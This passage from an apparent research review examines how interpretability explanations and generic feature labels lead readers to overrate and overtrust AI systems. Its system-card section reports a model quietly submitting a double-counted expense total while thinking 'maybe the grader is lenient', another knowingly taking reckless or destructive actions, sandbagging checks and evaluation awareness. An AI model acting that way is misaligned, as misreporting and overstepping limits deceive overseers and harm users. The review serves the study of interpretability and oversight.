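The two models disagreed, and newer ones may behave differently, so an automated description isn't necessarily overgeneral just because a language model wrote it. A researcher who asks a model for a label of a few words also leaves no room for most caveats. Tian and colleagues reported that some automatic descriptions in their experiments were too general, but they didn't compare them with descriptions by people.

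### Broader without being more believable

DeJesus and colleagues also found that their 1,578 participants judged findings in generic form to be more important than findings in the past tense. TheScienceBreaker's *How scientists communicate* gives an example in which the two forms differ by one word: people with dysphoria "are" or "were" less sensitive to positive information.

The 2026 study by Peters and colleagues measured something closer to belief than to importance. They showed 432 people 18 research findings, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each person saw some findings as plain generics, some in the past tense, and some with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each finding applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to do something with it, such as share it or read more.

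Averaged over people and the two language models, using the past tense instead of the generic form lowered ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points, but slightly raised credibility ratings, by 0.05 points. The generic form made findings seem broader without making them more believable. This counts against a simple version of premise 4, in which readers trust an explanation more because its wording mentions no exceptions.

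The ratings of breadth are also weaker evidence for premise 3 than they appear. The researchers acknowledge that someone who gives a generic a high rating may only be reporting how broad it sounds, without believing that the finding applies that widely. The study also didn't measure how widely each finding applied, so it can't show which ratings were too high. Earlier work with laypeople found no difference in breadth between generics and past-tense statements.

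### Understanding less than one thinks

Readers can also overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. People tend to think they understand how things work much better than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil called the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. To measure it, researchers ask people to rate their understanding of something familiar, such as a zip, write out how it works step by step, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is usually lower, and the size of the drop indicates how much they had overestimated their understanding.

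*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues (2021) that looked for this illusion in people who used explanations of an AI system. Each explanation presented a single prediction as the sum of contributions from the different inputs. In a loan decision, for instance, income might contribute positively and debt negatively. Users overestimated how much they had learned and drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single predictions.

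Readers can also infer more from an interpretability report than it says. The circuit that leads from Dallas to Austin explains Claude's answer to one prompt, but a reader may conclude that she now knows how Claude recalls capitals. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the prompts she hasn't seen may well look different. A prose reading is even narrower, because it describes a single activation.

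The usual test of the illusion would have to change before it could measure how much readers overrate an explanation, because it shows only that people misjudged their own understanding. A reader could admit that she has no idea how a feature works and still be certain that it activates on every harmful request.

### Answers the explanation didn't contain

Xuan and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. Half saw explanations of a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the rest of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements.

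The researchers chose these models because their workings are fully visible, so they could be sure every explanation was accurate and any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation. For each explanation, people judged one statement that it settled and one that it didn't. They answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct when the explanation settled the answer | Correct when it did not |
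|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | A chart of how much the model relied on each measurement | 68% | About 20% |
| Decision surface | A plot of how one person's result changed with two measurements | 85% | About 24% |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would alter one person's result | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | The tree or equation itself | 50% | About 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the coefficients of the researchers' regression. All are below 33%, the score people would get by picking one of the three answers at random. So when an explanation failed to settle a question, people tended to think it had, rather than just guessing.

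Readers were also far too confident, especially on questions that the explanation didn't settle. Across the four explanations, they answered about 64% of the settled questions correctly, with an average confidence of 72. They answered only about 28% of the other questions correctly, but their average confidence was still 67. If we treat confidence as a percentage, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 8 points to about 39. For feature importance and model architecture, people who wrongly gave a definite answer were significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

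Some of this may come from the design of the quiz. One statement about the feature importance chart was that a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart showed only how much each measurement mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the risk, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". But many people know that a high BMI is a risk factor for diabetes and may have answered from that knowledge. Their answer could be true of the model even though the chart didn't support it. The quiz also gave them a conclusion they might never have drawn on their own.

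Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that easily understood explanations are also more misleading seems too strong for a comparison of four explanations. Counterfactuals fit the conclusion, since they were harder to understand and misled fewer people. But the model architecture was the hardest to understand, and people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the feature importance chart or the decision surface. People who did well on questions that could be answered from the explanations did about as well as everyone else on questions that couldn't. Understanding an explanation didn't protect individual readers from reading too much into it, but there is little sign that it made them more likely to do so.

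The main finding could easily apply to feature descriptions. "This feature responds to harmful requests" describes when the feature activates. It doesn't cover whether the feature causes refusals, whether the model has other features for harm, or how many harmful requests the feature misses. A reader might think the description settles some of these questions, as people thought the chart settled the effect of BMI. Inferring that the feature causes refusals is especially risky, since Huang and colleagues found that neurons often had little or no causal effect related to their confident descriptions.

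### Whether experts read labels as shorthand

An interpretability researcher might reply that nobody in the field takes these labels literally, and that colleagues read "responds to harmful requests" as shorthand for something like "activates on many texts that seem to involve harmful requests, in the examples we looked at".

Experts in a field do seem to infer less from a generic about that field than laypeople do. In a 2026 study by Peters and colleagues, 240 of the 432 participants had a graduate or professional degree, and most of those 240 came from psychology or biomedicine, as did the findings they rated. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated plain generics 0.32 points lower for how widely they applied, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower.

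But experts don't seem to treat generic wording as shorthand for a more careful claim. Switching from a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of breadth by 0.49 points more than it lowered laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' by 0.24 points more. If experts added the missing caveats automatically, the switch should have affected them less than it affected laypeople, because both versions would mean nearly the same to them. Peters and colleagues conclude that experts notice the broad wording and distrust it.

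Readers can avoid overrating an explanation equally well by distrusting its generics or by reading them as shorthand. However, this caution may not extend beyond an expert's own field. Scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople in how widely they thought the generics applied. Their group was small, and their estimate was 0.23 points below that of laypeople, with a standard error of 0.15, so they might have been as cautious as the psychologists or no more cautious than laypeople. This uncertainty matters because a safety report's readers may include officials and scientists who have never worked with a sparse autoencoder.

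Interpretability researchers may also share more background than psychologists do. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their labels are rough, and people who write these labels every day know how they choose them. The participants in the 2026 study saw each finding as a single sentence with no context, which gave them less reason to assume the writer had left out caveats.

Other research gives less reason to rely on expertise. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used interpretability tools and found that many overtrusted and misused them. The tools charted how a model used its inputs, and these charts are closer to the explanations in Xuan and colleagues' experiment than to feature labels. In that experiment, people with more education were better at recognising what an explanation left out, but a technical background and knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference.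 However, only seven of the 200 participants reported at least moderate knowledge of machine learning, so the result is weak evidence about specialists.

A direct test would be to give feature labels to interpretability researchers and to other readers, and ask both groups what share of the inputs matching each label would activate the feature. Comparing their answers with measured recall would show whether either group was overconfident. If the researchers' estimates were accurate on average but no lower for features with low recall, they would be equally skeptical of every label and would still overestimate how often those features activate on matching inputs.

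## How explanations change trust in AI systems

Premise 4 is that judging an explanation favourably leads to more trust. Research on generic statements gives this little support, since people thought that findings stated generically applied more widely but did not find them more credible. Experiments with AI systems test the premise more directly, because participants have to decide whether to accept a system's answers. But most of these experiments compare an explanation with no explanation, and few compare different wordings.

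### Stated trust, agreement and discrimination

An explanation can affect three things that people often call trust. Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement is the share of its answers that they accept. Discrimination is how well they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish trust, which they define as psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, which they define as practical dependence based on consistent performance and verifiable outputs. Experimenters usually measure reliance by whether participants agree with the system, even though participants can seldom verify its outputs.

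In the invented example below, a system answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. One group of people sees only the answers, and another also sees explanations.

| | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Right answers accepted | 30 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 25 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Agreement | 55% | 65% |
| Answers judged correctly | 55% | 55% |

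People say they trust an AI system more, and agree with it more often, when its answers come with explanations. But they accept five more wrong answers as well as five more right ones, so they are no better at judging the system.

Whether higher agreement does harm depends on how often the system is right. If 90 of the 100 answers had been right, and people had accepted the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before, the explanations would have raised the share of correct judgements from 59% to 67%. Some experimenters make half the answers wrong so that people who accept everything do badly. This makes it easy to see when people are bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it overstates the harm to people who use a more accurate system.

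### Arguments for an answer and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

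The study compared five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's raw reasoning, the text it produces before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that reasoning. The fourth saw a different model's argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw a different model's arguments for and against it.

| Participants saw | Judged correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
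|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Raw reasoning | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

One-sided arguments raised the share of answers that people accepted as correct from 57.3% to 66.0%. Two-sided arguments left that share unchanged, but people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Their judgments were accurate 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for people who saw no explanation.

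Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well. People who saw the raw reasoning were as accurate as those who saw two-sided arguments, and the gap between how often they accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was about the same (21.0 and 20.8 points). People who saw summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Even people who saw one-sided arguments were more accurate than those who saw no explanation.

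The paper's measure of false trust complicates the conclusion further. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The rate was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. One-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers, but also many more right ones, so the rate was lower. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answers didn't know enough to tell which were right. That is plausible, but it implies that the one-sided arguments helped people somewhat.

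Any of these differences could be due to chance. Each group made about 200 judgements. If we treat these as independent, the difference in accuracy between two-sided arguments and no explanation is about 1.3 standard errors, and the rise in acceptance with one-sided arguments is about 1.8 standard errors. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests with these figures.

It is also unclear how much two-sided arguments have in common with a list of exceptions. In the paper's example, the model has solved a calculus problem correctly. The arguments against its answer consist of possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve an integral, with no evidence that the model made any of them. A list of harmful requests that a feature is known to miss would be much more specific.

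The study gives some direct evidence on premise 4, because participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They accepted more answers when they found the raw reasoning helpful (86.7%, compared with 35.6% when they didn't) and, if anything, judged the answers less accurately (55.8% correct, compared with 66.7%). But finding the reasoning helpful may not have caused them to accept the answers, since people who already believed an answer may have been more inclined to call the reasoning helpful.

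Participants found 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful, compared with 56.5% of the raw reasoning. Yet a different model wrote those arguments after seeing DeepSeek R1's answer, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached it.

How much an explanation helped also depended on what people already knew. Those who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem were most accurate without an explanation (80.0%). Those who said they couldn't solve it were least accurate without one (46.7%), and did better with the raw reasoning (58.9%) or two-sided arguments (56.7%). Some of these subgroups were very small. Most readers of a feature description are probably like the people who couldn't solve the problem, because they can't run the model to check the description.

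### Agreement with right and wrong answers

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that explanations raise agreement. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw answers from an imaginary language model called Theta before giving their own. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with a paragraph of supporting detail, and whether it included links to sources.

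When there were no links, explanations raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.) Explanations therefore helped people when Theta was right, but they also made people more likely to accept its mistakes. Although the increase was larger for right answers, people who saw explanations still accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones.

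People rated the quality of the justification almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also made people less inclined to check. When a wrong answer came without links, 65.3% of people said they would ask a follow-up question if it had no explanation, but only 27.6% if it had one. If readers of an interpretability report behave the same way, a satisfying explanation could stop them from asking about the cases it doesn't cover.

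Links to sources had a better effect. Without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68.2%. When wrong answers came with both links and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%, so the explanation undid much of the benefit. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

### Displays of a model's internal activity

The explanations in both experiments justified answers to questions. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested something closer to an interpretability account. They asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot that ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a chart of the personality their instructions were likely to produce.

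To make the chart, the researchers collected the model's responses to instructions that called for a trait, such as empathy, and to instructions that called for its opposite. They averaged the activations in each case and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction *b* for the trait. If *a* is the activation at the last token of a participant's instructions, the basic score for the trait is

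*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

Each score measures how far the activation extends in the direction of a trait. A circular chart shows the rescaled scores as wedges, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

After ten minutes of chatting, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the model at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those who had not (p = 0.042). But they were no more confident that they could predict the chatbot's unintended behaviour. They revised their instructions about as often as the others and ended up with similar chatbots. They still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

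The result for trust is weak. The groups differed significantly in final trust, but not in how much their trust changed over the experiment (p = 0.437). The people who saw the chart had reported slightly more trust before they saw it, though that difference wasn't significant. The difference in final trust was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, so it could easily be a fluke.

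If the effect is real, trusting the model more may not have been a mistake. Karny and colleagues found that before people saw the chart, they misjudged 11 of 15 traits. For example, they overestimated how honest their chatbots would be and underestimated how sycophantic. The chart might have corrected some of these errors, but participants didn't make new predictions after seeing it. It seems to have given one participant a useful warning. That person wrote that the chart had shown honesty was not a priority, despite explicit instructions to be honest, and that the chatbot had then given false information.

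The chart also shows how an explanation can leave out its own weaknesses. The researchers tested their scores on instructions written to express each trait at five levels. For five of the eight traits, including empathy and toxicity, the level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores. For hallucination, the tendency to make things up, it accounted for only 34%. When a user pointed at a trait, a box showed its name, a short description, its category, its opposite and a percentage, so users would have had little reason to trust the hallucination score less than the empathy score.

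*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people felt they understood an AI system with how well they could say what it was doing. The researchers trained AI players of the video game Ms. Pac-Man to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving or losing a life. They showed 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked which goal a player was pursuing. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

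People identified the right goal 53.0% of the time after watching a video of the player in a similar situation from its training. After reading a description of its next move, they were right only 28.7% of the time. Yet their ratings of how well the explanations had helped them understand the goal were almost equal, at 3.56 out of 5 for the video and 3.50 for the description. On the 48 occasions when people felt very confident after reading the description, they were right 20.8% of the time.

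The description of the next move could have been perfectly accurate. People went wrong by using it to infer a goal it didn't reveal, much as people in Xuan and colleagues' experiment drew conclusions their charts didn't support. So a sense of understanding, like the one in the illusion of explanatory depth, is poor evidence that an explanation has improved discrimination.

### Length, fluency and technical detail

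An explanation may make people overconfident because it is long, as well as because it leaves out exceptions. The evidence for the effect of length is fairly good. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

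People scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34. A third version was a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident after reading long explanations than short ones, and more confident after short ones than after the bare statement. But the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Discrimination was nearly the same with long explanations (0.54) as with the bare statement (0.57).

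This complicates the suspicion about simple explanations, because a description without exceptions is usually shorter than one that lists them. If length also raises trust in feature descriptions, a list of exceptions could reassure readers by its length while its content gave them reason to worry. The two effects might cancel out, and an experimenter who found equal trust in both descriptions could then wrongly conclude that exceptions make no difference.

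Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the model sounded. People were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". The researchers balanced these phrases across the questions, so the wording gave no clue about which answers were right. This is good evidence that wording alone can change how much people believe an answer.

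Saying "I am sure" is different from giving a description that allows no exceptions, although neither expresses doubt. A researcher can be certain that a feature misses requests about fraud, or unsure whether it activates on every harmful request. An experiment on how people respond to one kind of statement therefore can't settle how they respond to the other.

Stated certainty can also be useful. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the stated certainty roughly matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

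An explanation's content evidently matters as well as its length. In Palod and colleagues' study, two-sided arguments could run to 500 words, twice the limit for one-sided arguments, but people accepted fewer answers after reading them.

Fluency, or how smoothly a text reads, is another possible cause, but none of these experiments varied it by itself. Palod and colleagues speculate that raw reasoning persuades people because it resembles how a human expert would work through a problem. The raw reasoning in the paper's example is repetitive and often interrupted by self-checks, while the summary is tidy. If fluency were the main cause, the summaries should be more persuasive, but people judged 58.5% of answers correct after reading summaries and 64.5% after reading the raw reasoning. That difference could be due to chance, and the raw reasoning was also much longer.

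The best-known research on irrelevant technical detail comes from psychology. Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, with or without neuroscience that was irrelevant to the logic. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, the good explanations gave a mechanism, while the bad ones only restated the result. People found explanations more satisfying when they included the neuroscience. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins in which the neuroscience raised ratings most for bad explanations. Experts in that study thought it made the good explanations worse.

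Other researchers have doubted how general this effect is. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) wrote that attempts to replicate it and a related effect of brain images had largely failed. In their own experiments, people found a neuroscience study persuasive when its result agreed with their beliefs, and criticised the same study when it did not. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several further studies that failed to reproduce the original finding about brain images. Those failures are weaker evidence against an effect of irrelevant neuroscience in written explanations.

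An interpretability report can include details that might work like irrelevant neuroscience, such as a feature's number, its layer or its exact activation on an example. These details help someone who wants to repeat the work, but they don't make the description more likely to be true. They might make it more convincing, though none of these studies tested that.

Labels can also make explanations more appealing. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred explanations that gave a phenomenon an empty label. "The model refused because its refusal feature activated" could be such an explanation. If researchers chose the label only because the feature activates when the model refuses, the sentence adds little until someone shows that the feature helps cause refusals.

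*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) examines whether people trust an AI model more than they should when its explanation contains more information. As the title indicates, they did in one deliberately extreme case, giving unjustified support to highly discriminatory models. The paper also discusses "placebic" explanations, which contain nothing useful but persuade people by appearing informative. This is nearly the opposite of the suspicion about simple explanations, because people overrate these explanations for how much they seem to contain.

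### Explanations that admit exceptions

Most of these experiments are about answers, so applying them to mechanisms takes some care. Kim and colleagues point out that the explanations in their study give reasons why an answer is correct, which may not be the reasons the model gave it. A feature description is itself the claim that readers accept or reject, and the nearest equivalent to Theta's supporting paragraph is the set of activating texts shown beside it. If the results carry over, those texts would make readers more willing to accept both accurate and inaccurate descriptions.

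*How do I fool you?* (2019) tested explanations of a model's overall behaviour. Experts in the relevant field saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The underlying model was always the same, but they were unwilling to deploy it in the two cases where what they saw included race and gender. This suggests that leaving something out of an explanation can protect people's trust in a model. But people have reason to object to a model that uses race and gender even if the explanation has no exceptions, so the study can't show how people respond to exceptions.

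The form of an explanation doesn't always affect trust. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, 750 people watched a chatbot diagnose either migraine or temporal arteritis, a less common disease. The chatbot gave one of three kinds of explanation or none. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect trust for either disease (p = 0.65 for migraine, p = 0.09 for temporal arteritis). The researchers suggest that explanations matter more when people know little about the disease. Most people know little about the features of a language model, so the way someone describes those features may influence them more easily.

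None of these studies varied only whether an explanation of a model's behaviour admits exceptions. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave the two populations as about 213 million and 430 million. Another answered "yes" to whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't.

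People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The echidna is an exception to the claim about mammals, so this result suggests that people can use an exception when an explanation mentions one. But Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, and they analysed the three questions together, so people may have found the answers with contradictory explanations less plausible to begin with. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to give people the same answer about mammals with two explanations of equal length, only one of which mentions the echidna.

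## How to report the cases an explanation does not cover

Readers can allow for an exception such as the echidna only if somebody tells them about it. Interpretability researchers often describe the limits of their explanations, but they don't always quantify those limits or put the numbers beside the claims they apply to.

### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku as attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt and one word of the response. Its nodes are features, words of the prompt and possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly one node directly influenced another.

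Before presenting any examples, the researchers say that their method succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the examples are a biased sample, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Readers who start at the beginning therefore learn about the failures before seeing a success. But the researchers also say this rate is hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of which graphs were satisfying, so readers can't work out how often the method would succeed on a particular kind of prompt.

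In a post for general readers, Anthropic wrote that the method "sheds light on a part of what happens" when Claude responds to these prompts. This refers to how much of each response the graphs explain, which is a separate limit from the share of prompts they work for.

Error nodes show what is missing within a single graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) subtract the readable substitute's output from the original model's at each layer and word, and add the difference back as an error node. With these corrections, the graph's output exactly matches the original model's on the prompt being traced. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs, so anyone tracing a path backwards has to stop there.

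Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a malware request written in jumbled letters, and it refused. In the graph of this refusal, almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They published the graph among the paper's limitations, where readers can see an example of the method failing.

The team also scores how much of a graph the error nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of direct influence on the important nodes that comes from features or prompt words. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that travels along paths that avoid error nodes. One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. This gap is unsurprising, because if 80% of the influence is explained at each step, only about 64% is explained over two steps. A graph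 of the same prompt built with a simpler kind of substitute scored 0.78 and 0.37, so completeness alone would barely distinguish the two substitutes.

These scores also measure how much is lost when a graph is simplified, because the researchers count the nodes they drop for readability as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and 0.58. The diagrams in the two papers are simpler still, because the researchers group features by hand and leave out parts they find boring. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, so most readers will look at a version with no measure of what it omits.

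Error nodes also mark only one kind of omission. They don't mark the method's failure to explain why the model attended to some earlier words and not others, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model instead of approximating them. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, B, to a feature on the correct option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A completeness score can therefore be high even when the most important step is missing.

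### Limits that drop out of summaries

A paper can report exceptions in one place and omit them in another. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of the model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One feature represented these biases. It activated on all 100 short texts tested when they were laid out as conversations between a person and an assistant, but on only one of the same texts without that layout. Five related features activated on 100%, 19%, 68%, 92% and 100% of the conversations.

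In the paper's discussion, the researchers write that the bias features "activated all the time, in any dialog" with this layout. The test supports this for three of the six features. Another was inactive in 81 of 100 conversations, which someone who read only the discussion would not expect.

The stakes are higher in system cards, where companies report safety tests of their new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as "practical tools" for investigating the model's behaviour. By November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic was using interpretability research, monitoring and outside testing to assess models that suspected, more often than any other recent Claude model, that they were being evaluated.

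In the summary of the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The claim about awareness is a typical generic statement, with no word like "sometimes" to limit it. A reader can't tell from that sentence whether the analyses found signs of awareness in nearly every case or in a few.

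Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a search for thoughts the model had not expressed. A Claude-based investigator compared prose readings of the model's activations with what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed them. In one example, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that it might count a receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would note the overlap, but the prose readings included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Its final report gave the double-counted total without a note.

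Anthropic notes just before listing the themes that its monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning and that the activations came from an earlier version of the model. This is the right place for such a warning, but Anthropic doesn't report in this section how many transcripts the investigator examined, how many showed each theme or how often the readings were wrong. One theme reads, "When producing invented facts, the model internally represents the content as a fabrication." This wording covers every case of invented facts, including any that the model doesn't represent as fabricated.

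The next section of the same card, on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), shows that such counts can fit in a page. Anthropic sampled 500 transcripts from evaluations on biological and chemical weapons, 200 from those on cybersecurity and 150 from those on AI research. A language model flagged 18 of the 850 as at least slightly suspicious or strange. In 16 of those, the tested model had found a way to score more points and decided against using it. Anthropic describes the other two individually.

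It would be unfair to expect the same precision from a search for things worth investigating, and a rate among flagged transcripts wouldn't apply to ordinary use. But Anthropic could have reported how many flagged transcripts showed each theme and run the same search on unflagged transcripts. If the readings mentioned a grader about equally often in both sets, the theme would do little to explain what goes wrong in the flagged ones. These cards all come from one company, so they are also a poor guide to how common the problem is.

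### Anchors and the two numbers they need

An older method made exceptions part of the explanation's format. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin explain a model's prediction with a rule that is nearly sufficient for it. For example, if a model classifies the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor might be the presence of both "not" and "bad". Each rule comes with two numbers. If *x* is the original input and *z* is another input, they are

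precision = P(*z* gets the same prediction as *x*, given that *z* satisfies the rule)

coverage = P(*z* satisfies the rule)

The method estimates precision by keeping the words in the rule, replacing some of the others and checking how often the prediction stays the same. It looks for rules whose precision is very likely to exceed a threshold, such as 95%, and chooses the one with the highest coverage. So a published anchor can have exceptions, but the reader knows roughly how many to expect.

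An anchor's coverage is the share of inputs to which its rule applies, whereas for attribution graphs coverage meant the share of prompts for which the method gave a usable explanation. An exception to an anchor is an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction, so the anchor's precision is one minus its exception rate. For a feature description, one minus the exception rate is called recall.

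Precision and coverage have to appear together because it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse. Adding conditions to a rule usually leaves fewer exceptions, but the rule then applies to fewer inputs. A rule with 99% precision and 1% coverage is almost always right when it applies, but it does not apply to 99 of every 100 inputs. Feature descriptions need both precision and recall for a similar reason. A feature that activates on one harmful request and nothing else has perfect precision but almost no recall.

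Neither number shows which cases are exceptions, and both depend on the inputs used to measure them. An anchor that holds for 95% of slightly altered film reviews may hold for a smaller share of political speeches.

### Choosing examples that could count against a description

Examples can show readers where a description fails, if the researcher doesn't choose only the most impressive ones. Leavitt and Morcos warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that visual inspection makes it easy to pick flattering examples, even unintentionally. They also repeat Huszár's example of a unit in an image model that responds most to random visual noise, like television static. A program that searches for the unit's ideal input may produce a plain grey square instead.

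Showing randomly chosen examples is a good defence against cherry-picking. Ameisen and colleagues display 50 features sampled at random from several layers of each of the two models they studied, alongside the features in their case studies. Readers can use the random sample to judge whether the case-study features are unusually clear. For each feature, the paper also shows texts that activate it weakly, so readers can check whether the description still fits.

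A researcher can't find what a feature misses by looking only at texts that activate it. She has to sample from all the texts that fit the feature's description. If the description is "harmful requests", she would draw 20 harmful requests at random and mark the ones that activate the feature. Twenty examples give only a rough estimate of recall, but they are easy to read, and she might notice a pattern in the misses.

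Near-miss examples, which are inputs close to the edge of what a description covers, can separate two descriptions that fit the same activating texts. Ameisen and colleagues first thought from activating texts that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it turned out to represent adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The sum 16 + 29 fits both descriptions, but 17 + 28 fits only the first. Showing that the feature stays inactive on 17 + 28 would rule out the first description.

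Addition is also unusual because researchers can test a feature on every pair of numbers in a range and display all the results. The team found that it had made many mistakes when labelling these features from examples alone, and wondered how much worse the errors must be for features related to refusal. Nobody can list every harmful request, so a researcher can include only the near misses she thinks of, and she can't calculate an exception rate from cases she chose herself.

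Even a small set of prompts can show that a description is too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completed with the word "during". Many features seemed to make the model say "during", but none activated on all 12.

### One description written three ways

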